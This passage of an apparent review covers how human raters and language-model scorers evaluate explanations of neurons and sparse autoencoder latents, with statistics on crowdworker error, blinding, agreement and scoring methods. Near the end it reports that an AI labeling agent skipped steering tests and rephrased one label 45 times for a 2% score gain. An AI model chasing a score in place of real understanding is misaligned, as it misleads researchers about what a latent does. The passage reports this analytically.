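Suppose the guided draw gives 40% of its probability to the 50 images that show the concept. Each of them is then 400 times as likely to be drawn as usual, and about 72 of the 180 draws in a sample will be of these images. Each of those draws has a weight of 1/400, so together they count as 0.18 images out of 180, or 0.1%, which is the true share of such images in the dataset. The workers therefore see many relevant images, and the estimate still describes the whole dataset.

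How much this saves depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. In a simulation without worker mistakes, the researchers grouped ResNet-50 units by how well SigLIP could detect their concepts. Where detection was nearly perfect, guided sampling cut the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9% of its true value. For the roughly one in ten units where SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error was 27% with or without guided sampling. A concept that takes a pathologist to recognize could easily fall into that group, unless the guide model was trained on similar images.

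### Combining noisy votes

Workers' mistakes do the most damage when a concept is rare. The researchers estimate that a Mechanical Turk worker wrongly judges about 23% of images. If one such worker labeled all 50,000 images for a concept that appears in 50, they would wrongly mark about 11,500 images as showing it and correctly mark only 38 or 39. Majority votes reduce errors, but with three workers per image the majority would still be wrong about 13% of the time.

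The error rate depends on the concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), measured an error rate of only 13% on five units with clear concepts such as lizards. Harder concepts are one plausible reason the rate was higher in the later test, which used ten units.

The researchers' alternative to majority voting is Bayesian aggregation, which combines the votes with a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone votes. If k of m workers say yes and each errs with probability e, then:

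odds after voting = odds before voting × ((1 − e) / e)^(2k − m)

With e = 0.23, each yes multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and each no divides them by the same number. The prior can be a fixed 5% for every image, or it can come from SigLIP's score for that image. For three workers, the methods give these values:

| Yes votes | Average | Majority | Bayesian, 5% prior | Bayesian, SigLIP says 1% | Bayesian, SigLIP says 60% |
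|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

Two yes votes out of three are weak evidence for a rare concept, because false alarms on ordinary images are common. The SigLIP prior can also outweigh the workers' votes. If SigLIP gives an image a 1% chance of showing the concept and all three workers see it there, the estimated probability is still only 27%. This is sensible when SigLIP is reliable, but risky when it has never learned the concept.

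The formula assumes that each worker errs independently and equally often on every image, which doesn't hold when workers lack the same knowledge. If none of the three workers knows that an apiary is a place where people keep beehives, all three may say no to a picture of one. With the 5% prior, the formula then gives a 0.1% chance that the picture shows an apiary, and adding workers with the same gap would lower that estimate further.

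The published agreement figures suggest that mistakes did cluster. If workers erred independently on 23% of images, and equally often in both directions, Fleiss' kappa could not exceed (1 − 2 × 0.23)² = 0.29, but workers in the ten-unit test reached 0.395. Lopsided mistakes could explain some of this, since the limit rises to 0.39 if every mistake is a miss. More likely, some images or concepts were much harder than others. The researchers tried letting the error rate in the formula vary by image, but this did slightly worse, perhaps because even nine votes are too few to estimate a separate rate for each image.

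### How well the savings hold up

To check their techniques, the researchers needed units with a known correlation, so they described each test unit by an ImageNet category and treated the dataset's labels as the truth. In a simulation, they flipped 23% of these labels at random to imitate workers' errors. They then tested the techniques on Mechanical Turk with ten ResNet-50 units, 600 images per unit and nine workers per image.

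*Beyond Top Activations* reports that guided sampling needs about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy, and Bayesian aggregation about 3 times fewer ratings per image. Together they make an evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The combined figure comes from the simulation, but combining the techniques also gave the best results in the real test. In the large study that followed, evaluating 1,000 unit-description pairs cost $2,160, while the older approach would have cost about $90,000. Three workers labeled 180 images for each pair, at $0.004 per label.

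At that budget, the researchers expect the correlation for a single pair to be off by 20% to 25% of its true value. That is accurate enough for averages over 100 units, but rough for judging whether one particular description is right.

Workers' ratings also improved accuracy only modestly, since SigLIP without any human labels had an error only about 15% higher than the human study. With the fixed 5% prior, matching SigLIP's accuracy took about 800 human evaluations per unit. A model is therefore a serious alternative to crowdworkers on everyday categories. The test provides little evidence about specialist categories, where both the workers and SigLIP may be wrong.

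### Which explanation methods did best

The large study compared five methods for automatically describing units, using 100 units from each of two networks. The table gives the average correlation for each method under two ways of combining the workers' votes.

| Method | How it finds a description | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ViT, 5% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
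| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the full range of activations | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to phrases with an image-text model | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | Searches the dataset's own class labels | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has language models describe the top examples | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
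| MAIA | Has a language model run experiments on the unit | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, probably because it was the only method designed to explain the full range of activations. The two methods built on language models did no better than the simpler ones, partly because they focus on the top examples and produce descriptions that are too specific. This problem would have been hard to detect in a study that showed workers only top examples. Even the best scores are low, so most descriptions capture only a small part of what a unit does.

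Linear Explanations ranked first, but the size of its lead is less certain than its rank. Its descriptions were chosen partly using SigLIP's scores, so a SigLIP prior may favor it. With the 5% prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant on either network (p = .06 and p = .43), although it still beat the other three methods on both.

This project also includes a small comparison between crowdworkers and method experts. Three of the researchers labeled 150 images for each of the ten units in the Mechanical Turk test, and their kappa was 0.774, about twice the workers' 0.395. The gap may not be due to expertise, because the researchers had picked the categories themselves and chosen ones they considered unambiguous. They also had more reason to be careful than the workers, who earned five cents for a set of 15 images and spent about a second on each. Testing laypeople with as much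 time and motivation as the researchers would show how much of the gap comes from effort.

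## Researchers rating sparse autoencoder features

Crowdworkers were the judges in the large studies of image networks. Most published human ratings of language model latents come from interpretability researchers, often the people who trained the SAE. The two authors who judged attention-layer latents and the Slack group that scored latents for *Sparse Feature Circuits* are typical.

Researchers rate features themselves partly because it is convenient. A paper about a new kind of SAE may need only a few hundred ratings, which a few colleagues can supply without anyone having to recruit, train or pay crowdworkers. Researchers also already know how to read the material. Besides the text that activates a latent, they often look at lists of the words that the latent makes the model more or less likely to produce next, which a newcomer would need some teaching to understand.

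Researchers who rate their own SAEs want the latents to be interpretable, which can bias their ratings. The usual remedy is to blind them to which method produced each latent.

### One blinded rater in 2023

In 2023 a team at Anthropic trained SAEs on a small language model and wanted to know whether the latents were easier to interpret than the model's neurons. One member of the team did all the scoring without knowing which items were latents. The same person had helped write the scoring rules, which had four main items:

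| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the words that activate the item | 0–5 |
| Fit with the words that the item makes the model more likely to produce | 0–3 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

Many neurons that seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations have several at weaker ones. The team therefore divided the activations into 11 ranges and sampled evenly from them. The rater scored 412 ranges from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for the latents and 0 for the neurons. The rater usually could not form any hypothesis for the neurons.

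The blinding was probably weaker than it sounds, because a rater who keeps finding either a clear pattern or none can soon guess which items are neurons. Even so, bias is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap. The latents' score of 12 is less certain, because only one person rated them and a more skeptical colleague might have given them an 8.

### Comparing a new SAE with an older one

Bias can more easily create or hide a small difference between two kinds of SAE. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the Gated SAE, which determines separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. This corrects older SAEs' systematic underestimation of activations. The team also wanted to know whether the Gated SAE's latents were easier to interpret.

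Five raters judged 150 latents from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The paper calls them experts, and its acknowledgments mention a colleague's help with labeling, which suggests that the raters were team members and their colleagues. Each rater looked for an explanation of the latent's behavior, particularly on the examples that activated it most, and then rated whether the latent was interpretable as Yes, Maybe or No.

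The team counted No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, then paired each Gated latent with an older-style latent that the same rater had judged from the same layer and site (the part of the layer). Pairing removes differences in strictness between raters, because a strict rater lowers both scores in a pair.

| Latents compared | Average advantage of Gated SAEs | 90% confidence interval | One-sided p |
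|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | .060 |
| Feed-forward (MLP) outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | .003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | .47 |
| Residual stream, which carries information between layers | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | .59 |

An advantage of 0.13 is equivalent to about one latent in eight moving up a step, from No to Maybe or from Maybe to Yes. The team concluded that Gated latents are at least comparable to the older kind in interpretability, but could not definitively call them more interpretable. Judging by the width of the interval, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of about 0.2. The clear result for feed-forward outputs would still be significant after correcting for testing three sites, so the overall average may hide a real gain in one part of the network.

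The blinding partly failed because a debugging problem meant the raters judged Gemma's attention latents separately, so they knew which site these latents came from. They still didn't know which SAE each latent came from, and both latents in a pair shared a site, so this shouldn't bias the main comparison. Comparisons between sites are more open to bias, because a rater who expects attention latents to be obscure could rate them lower.

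The study also found signs that the raters applied different standards. Differences between their ratings were significant for Gemma (p = .03) but not for Pythia (p = .13), and the team acknowledged a significant subjective component in the labels. Each of the 150 Pythia ratings and 192 Gemma ratings covered a different latent. This was a sensible design for comparing two SAEs, since new latents add more information than repeat ratings do, but it means that kappa can't be calculated and that how often two raters would disagree about the same latent is unknown.

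### The follow-up with three kinds of SAE

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used much the same design to compare Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input. JumpReLU SAEs, which the paper proposed, switch off any latent below a learned threshold. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, giving 405 ratings. They saw examples from the latent's full range of activation and decided whether it was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it responds mainly to one thing.

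The three kinds received similar ratings, but with only 135 ratings each, a modest difference could have gone undetected. If about half of the answers were Yes, a comparison of two kinds would miss a true gap of ten percentage points more than 60% of the time.

The same paper also scored latents by having a language model, Gemini Flash, write an explanation of each one and then try to predict its activations from that explanation. This automated test covered 1,000 latents per SAE, compared with five in the human study, and found small differences between the three kinds of SAE. It also included an SAE with random weights, which did much worse. All 81 SAEs in the human study were trained, so the study cannot show how often its raters would have said Yes to latents from one with random weights.

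### Biases that blinding does not remove

Blinding does not reduce a bias that applies to every latent. Suppose 50% of the latents in one SAE and 60% in another have a clear meaning, and a hopeful rater also accepts half of the rest. The rater would accept 75% and 80%, which overstates both shares and narrows the gap from ten points to five. Such leniency therefore makes raters more likely to find two SAEs "similarly interpretable", which is roughly what both of these studies concluded.

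Blinding may also fail when the raters are experts. A Gated SAE has a threshold that suppresses weak activations, which older SAEs tend to produce in large numbers. A rater who knows this might sometimes guess the type of SAE from a latent's activations, whereas a layperson wouldn't know what to look for. Researchers could check for this by asking raters at the end to guess which SAE each latent came from.

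### Two authors look for intruders

Paulo and Belrose also rated their own latents, but they used the intruder task, which has correct answers. An author who hopes a latent is meaningful can raise its score only by finding the intruder more often, not by judging it generously.

The latents came from SAEs at four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. In each trial, the four activating passages came from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the intruder was a passage that activated other latents but not this one. The authors did not know which tenth they were looking at. They also mixed the latents at random, because a person remembers passages from earlier trials of the same latent, whereas a language model sees each trial separately.

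They found the intruder 65% of the time on 56 latents, compared with 20% from guessing. On the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Given that spread, the average for another random sample of 56 latents could easily have been between 58% and 72%.

These scores show that two people who know SAEs well can see a pattern in most of the latents, including at activations well below the maximum. No laypeople did the same trials, so it's unclear how much of the 65% came from expertise.

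Scores for single latents are much noisier than the average. If a rater is right about a latent 65% of the time in the long run, luck alone moves the score by about 24 points in either direction with four trials and 12 points with fifteen. Most latents had 10 to 20 trials. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* describes a design with a median of 42 trials per latent, which would reduce the variation to about 7 points.

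### How closely the two authors agreed

Paulo and Belrose measured agreement between two people on 40 latents, with three to five trials each, and found a correlation of 0.87. That is surprisingly high for so few trials. If the two had equal skill but saw different passages, luck would limit the correlation to about 0.5. They probably answered the same trials, so an easy or hard set of passages moved both scores in the same direction. If so, the 0.87 shows that the two read the same passages similarly, but it is weaker evidence of how well a few trials measure a latent.

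Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, also did the task. Across the 56 latents, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and an ordinary correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. The human scores were noisy enough that even a perfect substitute for the human raters would probably have reached only about 0.9. On the smaller set of 40 latents, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Both figures come from the same latents, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, and a paper with only one human rater could have reported either.

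The human scores were mostly higher than Claude's, despite the high correlation between them. Paulo and Belrose took this as a good sign because it suggests that the model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Memory may explain part of the difference. After fifteen trials on one latent, a person has seen up to 60 passages that activate it, even if other latents came in between.

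### Two validation studies from 2026

In two later studies, people checked a language model's judgments. They were SAE researchers in one study and had no stated background in interpretability in the other.

Liu and colleagues built DAFI, an AI agent that describes what activates a latent, what the latent makes the model more likely to produce, and how the two are connected. For example, one latent responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A language model grades the proposed connection from 1 to 5. To check these grades, the two SAE researchers rated how plausible the connections were for their 40 latents, without seeing the grades.

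The two researchers agreed strongly on plausibility, with a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.841. This weighting counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. In 38 of the 40 cases, one researcher agreed with the system on whether a connection deserved at least a 4, and the other agreed with it in 37.

Their lower kappa of 0.576 was for naming the type of connection. "Equivalent" means the input and output express the same concept, "Shift" means they express different but related concepts, and "Break" means no connection is evident. DAFI's analysis labels the tourism latent a Shift, and it labels a latent that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" as Equivalent. Even someone experienced with SAEs could reasonably dispute either label, since destinations are part of tourism and mortar is only one construction material.

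This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that 63.7% of 215 latents are Shifts. The authors reviewed those labels with help from a language model. If two experienced researchers choose different labels for 12 of 40 latents, another team could get a noticeably different percentage.

Liu and colleagues chose latents with low, middle and high system scores, which probably raised the agreement on plausibility. In the full set of 250, 80% passed all the system's checks, so a random sample would have contained mostly good connections, and kappa would probably have been lower.

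Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, recruited three annotators with high-school-level English at a university and paid them the standard campus rate. For each of 30 latents, the annotators read text that activated it, summed up the pattern in a sentence of at most 30 words, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. GPT-5-mini did the same prediction task using an explanation that another language model had written.

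The annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. Since every prediction was a yes or a no, any two annotators must have agreed on at least 94% of passages. Much of this agreement is beyond what chance would produce. In the paper's sample set for a latent about round shapes, six of the 15 passages contain the word "round" or "circular". If judges said yes that often but at random, they would agree 52% of the time, so a 97.3% match would correspond to a kappa of about 0.94.

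Jin and colleagues also gave each latent a score, the share of its 15 passages that a judge predicted correctly. The correlation between the annotators' scores and GPT-5-mini's averaged only 0.74. The two results are compatible. GPT-5-mini's average score was about 92% on larger samples from the same kinds of SAE, so most latents probably scored near the top of the scale. One different answer changes a latent's score by almost seven percentage points, which is enough to change the ranking of latents with similar scores.

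### Why these figures cannot rank the groups

It is tempting to read 97.3% as better than a kappa of 0.841 and conclude that people with ordinary English make better raters than researchers. The results measure different things:

| Study | Raters | Task | Agreement with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two people, with authors as raters | Find the intruder, 40 latents | Each other | Correlation 0.87 |
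| Paulo and Belrose | Authors | Find the intruder, 56 latents | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Correlation 0.84 to 0.85 |
| Liu and colleagues | Two SAE researchers | Rate plausibility, 40 latents | Each other | Weighted kappa 0.841 |
| Liu and colleagues | The same two | Choose one of three relations, 40 latents | Each other | Kappa 0.576 |
| Jin and colleagues | Three university recruits | Predict activation, 30 latents | GPT-5-mini | 97.3% match, correlation 0.74 |

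The tasks differ most in difficulty. Spotting "circular" in a short passage is easier than deciding whether a link between two concepts is plausible. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the same two people rated the same 40 latents, and their agreement fell from strong to middling when the question changed. The annotators in the study by Jin and colleagues might have done no better on the harder question, and the researchers might have matched GPT-5-mini just as closely on the easier one.

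The latents and statistics also differ. One sample was deliberately varied, while the other probably contained mostly easy latents. Percentage agreement, unlike kappa, includes matches that occur by chance, and a correlation ignores whether one judge scores everything higher than another. Agreement with a language model also differs from agreement between people, since a person and a model can share a mistake.

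Even the groups are not clearly defined, because we know the annotators' English level and where they were recruited, but not whether any of them had studied machine learning. A proper comparison would give both groups the same latents and questions. Asking three students to rate the 40 connections from the study by Liu and colleagues would take little effort and would show whether SAE experience changes the answers.

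### When authors make good raters

Authors understand the task. They know that a latent may respond to a single word or to a whole context, and that a theme in the strongest examples may not hold in weaker ones. They also have a reason to read carefully, which crowdworkers paid a few cents per task may lack.

Researchers' stake in the result is the most obvious objection to using them as raters, and the easiest to address. Blinding protects a comparison between two methods from this bias, and an answer key protects the score on an intruder task. Dividing the work also helps, as in the Gated SAE study, where one researcher developed the new method and another designed and analyzed the human ratings. Without an answer key, a team's claims about the absolute share of interpretable latents deserve less trust, because neither blinding nor dividing the work corrects for leniency that the whole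 team shares.

Shared assumptions are harder to remove. Researchers who have learned to look for a theme in activating text will tend to find the same theme, so they can agree with each other and still miss the same things. Liu and colleagues found that the input and output meanings were not equivalent for 70.7% of the latents they analyzed. The exact figure is uncertain, but a panel that reads only activating text would miss such differences even if its members agreed. *Jumping Ahead* raises a related doubt about how well interpretability ratings track what makes an SAE useful.

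Results from panels of one or two people also depend heavily on who is chosen. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the annotators' correlations with GPT-5-mini were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. The language model would have looked like a mediocre substitute for a person if the study had used only the second annotator, and like a good one if it had used only the third. Author panels have the same problem, and their members are more alike than a random group of readers would be.

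Blinded authors are a reasonable choice of raters for comparing two SAEs on ordinary text, especially if they use a task with an answer key and some of them rate the same latents. None of these studies tests whether they are also a reasonable choice for specialist text. For example, a passage in the annotators' instructions from Jin and colleagues mentions Valtrex as a treatment for herpes zoster. Any of the raters in this section could tell that the passage is about medicine, but an SAE researcher may be no better than a student at noticing that a latent responds to antiviral drugs and not to antihistamines.

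## Feature labels written by researchers, contractors and language models

Writing a label leaves more room for expertise than grading one. A researcher can look beyond the top activating examples, test the latent on new sentences, and check how it changes the model's output. The label may include details that a quick reader would miss. But researchers now usually have language models score the labels, so a better label scores higher only if the scoring model can use the improvement.

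### Simulation scoring and the contractors of 2023

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was first given text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. Then, given only that explanation and some new text, it predicted the neuron's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word). The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

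Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on "so" in "Profits are so far steady" and 0 on the other four words. A simulator that predicts 6 for both "so" and "far" and 0 for the rest gets a correlation of 0.61. Predicting 3 instead of 6 would give the same score, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale.

A good correlation doesn't show that the explanation captures what the neuron does for the model. The team therefore also tried replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the model's output changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which in words is:

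ablation score = 1 − (output change with simulated activations) / (output change with the neuron held at its average)

A score of 1 means the model behaves as before, and 0 means the simulated values work no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

They also had contractors write explanations as a human baseline and evaluate other explanations. According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, GPT-4's explanations were worse than the humans', but the summary doesn't give the size of the gap. Most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. As Atkinson and Feucht note, people preferred higher-scoring explanations, so the score was at least roughly in line with human judgment.

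GPT-4's explanations of neurons can score highly and still be inaccurate. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took top-scoring explanations and tested whether each neuron activated on all the text that fit its description and on no other text. The average F1 score, which is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms, was 0.56. The explanations were also of little or no use for predicting the effect of changing the neuron. Among these explanations, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), but a weak correlation is likely when all the simulation scores are high.

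### An expert who could see the score

By 2024 the comparison had turned in favor of the language model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had four experts describe a few neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The expert with consistently higher scores, who was also an author, then described 100 more. This expert worked from the same examples as the automated explainer and could revise a description after checking its simulation score.

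On new text, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have favored the automated ones, so Choi and colleagues repeated the scoring with a simulator that had not been trained on them. The scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automated descriptions still scored about 10% higher.

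The number of attempts probably explains part of the explainer's lead. The expert tried three descriptions per neuron on average, while the explainer wrote 25 and kept the best. Choi and colleagues found that the best description's score rises steadily with the number of attempts. At the expert's pace, 25 attempts would have taken half an hour per neuron.

The higher-scoring description isn't always visibly more accurate. For one neuron, the explainer's description was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" with three examples, and it scored 0.83. The expert's description named the same topic with seven examples and scored 0.74.

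### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced predicted strengths with yes-or-no questions, which are cheaper to ask. Their open-source pipeline, Delphi, writes a label for each latent and scores it with two main tests:

| Test | What the scoring model sees | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The label and a set of unmarked passages | Whether each passage fits the label |
| Fuzzing | The label and passages with some words marked | Whether all the marked words in each passage fit the label |

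Half the passages in the experiments activated the latent, so guessing would score 50%. Labels assigned to latents at random had a median score of 51% on both tests.

A label's fuzzing and detection scores can differ a lot. One latent responds to words such as "is" in certain formal sentences, and its label mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. That label scored 90% on fuzzing, because the marks fell on the right kind of word, but 43% on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb.

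Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with people's ratings of how well 81 labels fit. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scores can therefore separate poor labels from decent ones, but choosing between two decent labels for the same latent is harder. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, scored 105 labels for 49 latents by simulation, with ten natural passages per latent. When Chen split a set of test passages in two, the two halves gave different best labels for roughly 25% to 30% of latents. Comparing human and machine labels therefore requires either many more passages or a large difference between them.

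### Researchers against Delphi on 27 latents

Parkhamchuk and Payne found a large difference in the opposite direction from the one they expected. Their study, posted by June 2026, came out of SPAR, a mentored research program in AI alignment, and used an SAE trained on layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

They first checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 latents against five criteria of their own. A good label should cover most of the activations, take one or two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 labels, 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the latent was about the output, three were hard to read, and two were wrong.

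Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an AI agent to fix these faults. It could test sentences it wrote, see its scores, and steer the model by raising or lowering a latent's activation while the model generates text. For comparison, interpretability researchers wrote labels using Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, where they could also test prompts and steer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the agent's and Delphi's labels and scored all three sets.

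| Measure | Researchers' labels | Agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Latents with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The embedding score measures how well the numerical similarity between a label and a passage distinguishes passages that activate the feature from those that don't. The post's opening summary compares the researchers' 58% on detection with the other methods' averages. Compared on the same measure, the researchers and Delphi differ by 27 points on detection and 16 points on the average.

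Although 27 latents is a small sample, the gap is very unlikely to be due to luck. If the three kinds of label were equally good, the researchers' labels would come first on at most one latent in only about 1 in 4,000 such studies. The result may not generalize, however, because all the latents come from one layer of one small model. The sample also doesn't show whether the agent or Delphi writes better labels, since each came first on 13 latents.

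### The "so far" latent

For one latent, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The researchers' label, which covered "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

Inaccuracy can't plausibly explain this drop. Every passage that contains "so far" fits both labels, so a careful reader with the longer label would do worse only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" but don't activate the latent. Suppose the test had 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, as in the experiments of Paulo and colleagues. There would have been 5 mistakes with the short label and 82 with the longer one. For inaccuracy to explain the extra 77, 77 of the 100 non-activating passages would have to contain "thus far" or "to date", but these phrases are far less common in ordinary text.

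The problem more likely lies in how Haiku applied the label. Delphi's standard prompt introduces the label as a feature of text, such as "male pronouns". A short phrase fits this format, but Haiku may have misapplied a label that lists words and the phrases they must appear in.

The short label already scored 97.5%, so the extra detail could raise the score by at most 2.5 points, even with a perfect scorer. If "thus far" and "to date" appear in only a small share of the activating passages, omitting them from the label barely lowers its score on a random sample, even though the longer label is more informative about the latent.

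### A latent that anticipates applications

Another of the researchers' labels was "this feature anticipates the next token being related to applications". It scored 55% on detection, close to chance, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

Delphi's label predicts where the latent is active, and 85.5% is a good result for that purpose. The researchers' label predicts what the model will write next, which detection doesn't test. To use it on a detection item, Haiku would have to infer at each point in a passage whether a word about applications was likely to follow.

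Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the latents they examined mainly affect the model's output, and they call all the automated labels for these latents wrong. That seems too strong for a label that predicts activation 85.5% of the time, though the label may well miss the latent's function. Paulo and colleagues found a similar latent that makes the model produce words about reputation. They point out that such latents also activate in contexts where the words they promote are likely to come next, but that their effect on output is easier to describe.

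The scores also influenced how the agent behaved. It rarely used steering, because knowing a latent's effect on output didn't raise its score. On one latent, it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times seeking a 2% gain. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

### Were the researchers' labels less accurate?

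The "so far" case shows that the scorer can badly undervalue a correct label, but not that it did so on most of the 27 latents. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the researchers' labels better, but they judge the labels by the five criteria that the researchers were writing to meet. Nobody outside the project rated the labels without knowing who wrote them.

The embedding scores somewhat favor the researchers, whose labels came within two points of Delphi's. This test doesn't require a language model to follow the label's conditions. However, embedding scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the labels are equally good.

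Another label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although manual testing had supported it. An uninformative label would score about 50%, so Haiku was classifying most passages incorrectly, either because the label was misleading or because Haiku misinterpreted it.

Detailed labels don't always score worse. Paulo and colleagues compared two labels for a latent that responds to "buffer". A narrow one described only things that separate or protect, and scored 74% on detection. A broader one added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 93%. Their scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, handled a list of alternatives well when the additions covered a substantial share of the activations. Some of the researchers' labels may have scored badly because their extra conditions covered too few activations.

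Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest another possibility, that all three methods are close to a ceiling set by the quality of the SAE. They sorted the latents by the share of total activation that falls on the single most common token:

| Share on one token | Latents | Researchers | Agent | Delphi | Best label for each latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
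| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

The best scores fall as activation spreads over more tokens, which is compatible with a ceiling on scores. But a ceiling can't explain the researchers' results, because their labels were furthest behind, by almost 22 points, on the latents dominated by one token, where high scores were clearly possible.

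Flaws in the test passages don't explain the gap either. Chen found that in fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a rule that checks only whether the middle token is marked reaches 97.9% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. Items built with current Delphi contain similar cues to the right answer, so a high fuzzing score is poor evidence that a label is good. But if Haiku had relied on these cues, all three sets of labels would have scored about the same. Chen also found that Delphi shows the explainer 10 of the 50 test examples for each latent. That could help Delphi's labels a little, but even 10 extra right answers would add only 20 points.

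### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The easiest check is to rescore the existing labels with a stronger language model from a different family, since Haiku wrote two of the three sets it scored. If the researchers' labels then scored as well as the others, their lower scores were due to how Haiku interpreted them.

The extra detail could be tested without a scorer, by measuring activations on inputs chosen for the purpose. For the "so far" latent, someone could collect sentences with "thus far" and "to date", along with near misses such as "so far away". If the latent is active on the first two phrases, the researchers' label correctly describes something that Delphi's omits. These sentences should be new to everyone who wrote a label.

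People could also do the detection task in Haiku's place. If they reach 95% with the longer "so far" label, the label is usable and the problem was Haiku's scoring. The scorers shouldn't know who wrote each label, and they would need enough background to understand it, since *Beyond Top Activations* warns that crowdworkers may prefer simple descriptions.

Causal labels need to be tested on how well they predict the effects of steering. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score measures how much more probability a language model assigns to a label after reading text generated with the latent turned up than after reading ordinary text. Labels should be compared at the same steering strength, because strong enough steering makes any effect obvious. In their data, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a label that gets 55% on detection could still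 do well on intervention scoring. The "applications" label clearly predicts that turning the latent up should produce more words about applications.

Testing labels on units whose correct descriptions are known would remove most of the dispute about criteria. Atkinson and Feucht describe such a test of MAIA, an agent that experiments on image networks. MAIA's developers built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, and human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people. This gives some reason to doubt that human labels are generally better and merely score badly, although the artificial neurons were built for images and may be simpler than a language model's latents.

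## Physicians and biologists judging features in small panels

Subject knowledge is most likely to change ratings when few people can read the material a model works with, such as hospital notes or protein sequences. But few physicians and biologists have time to rate features, so their panels are small.

### A physician and a trainee look for intruders

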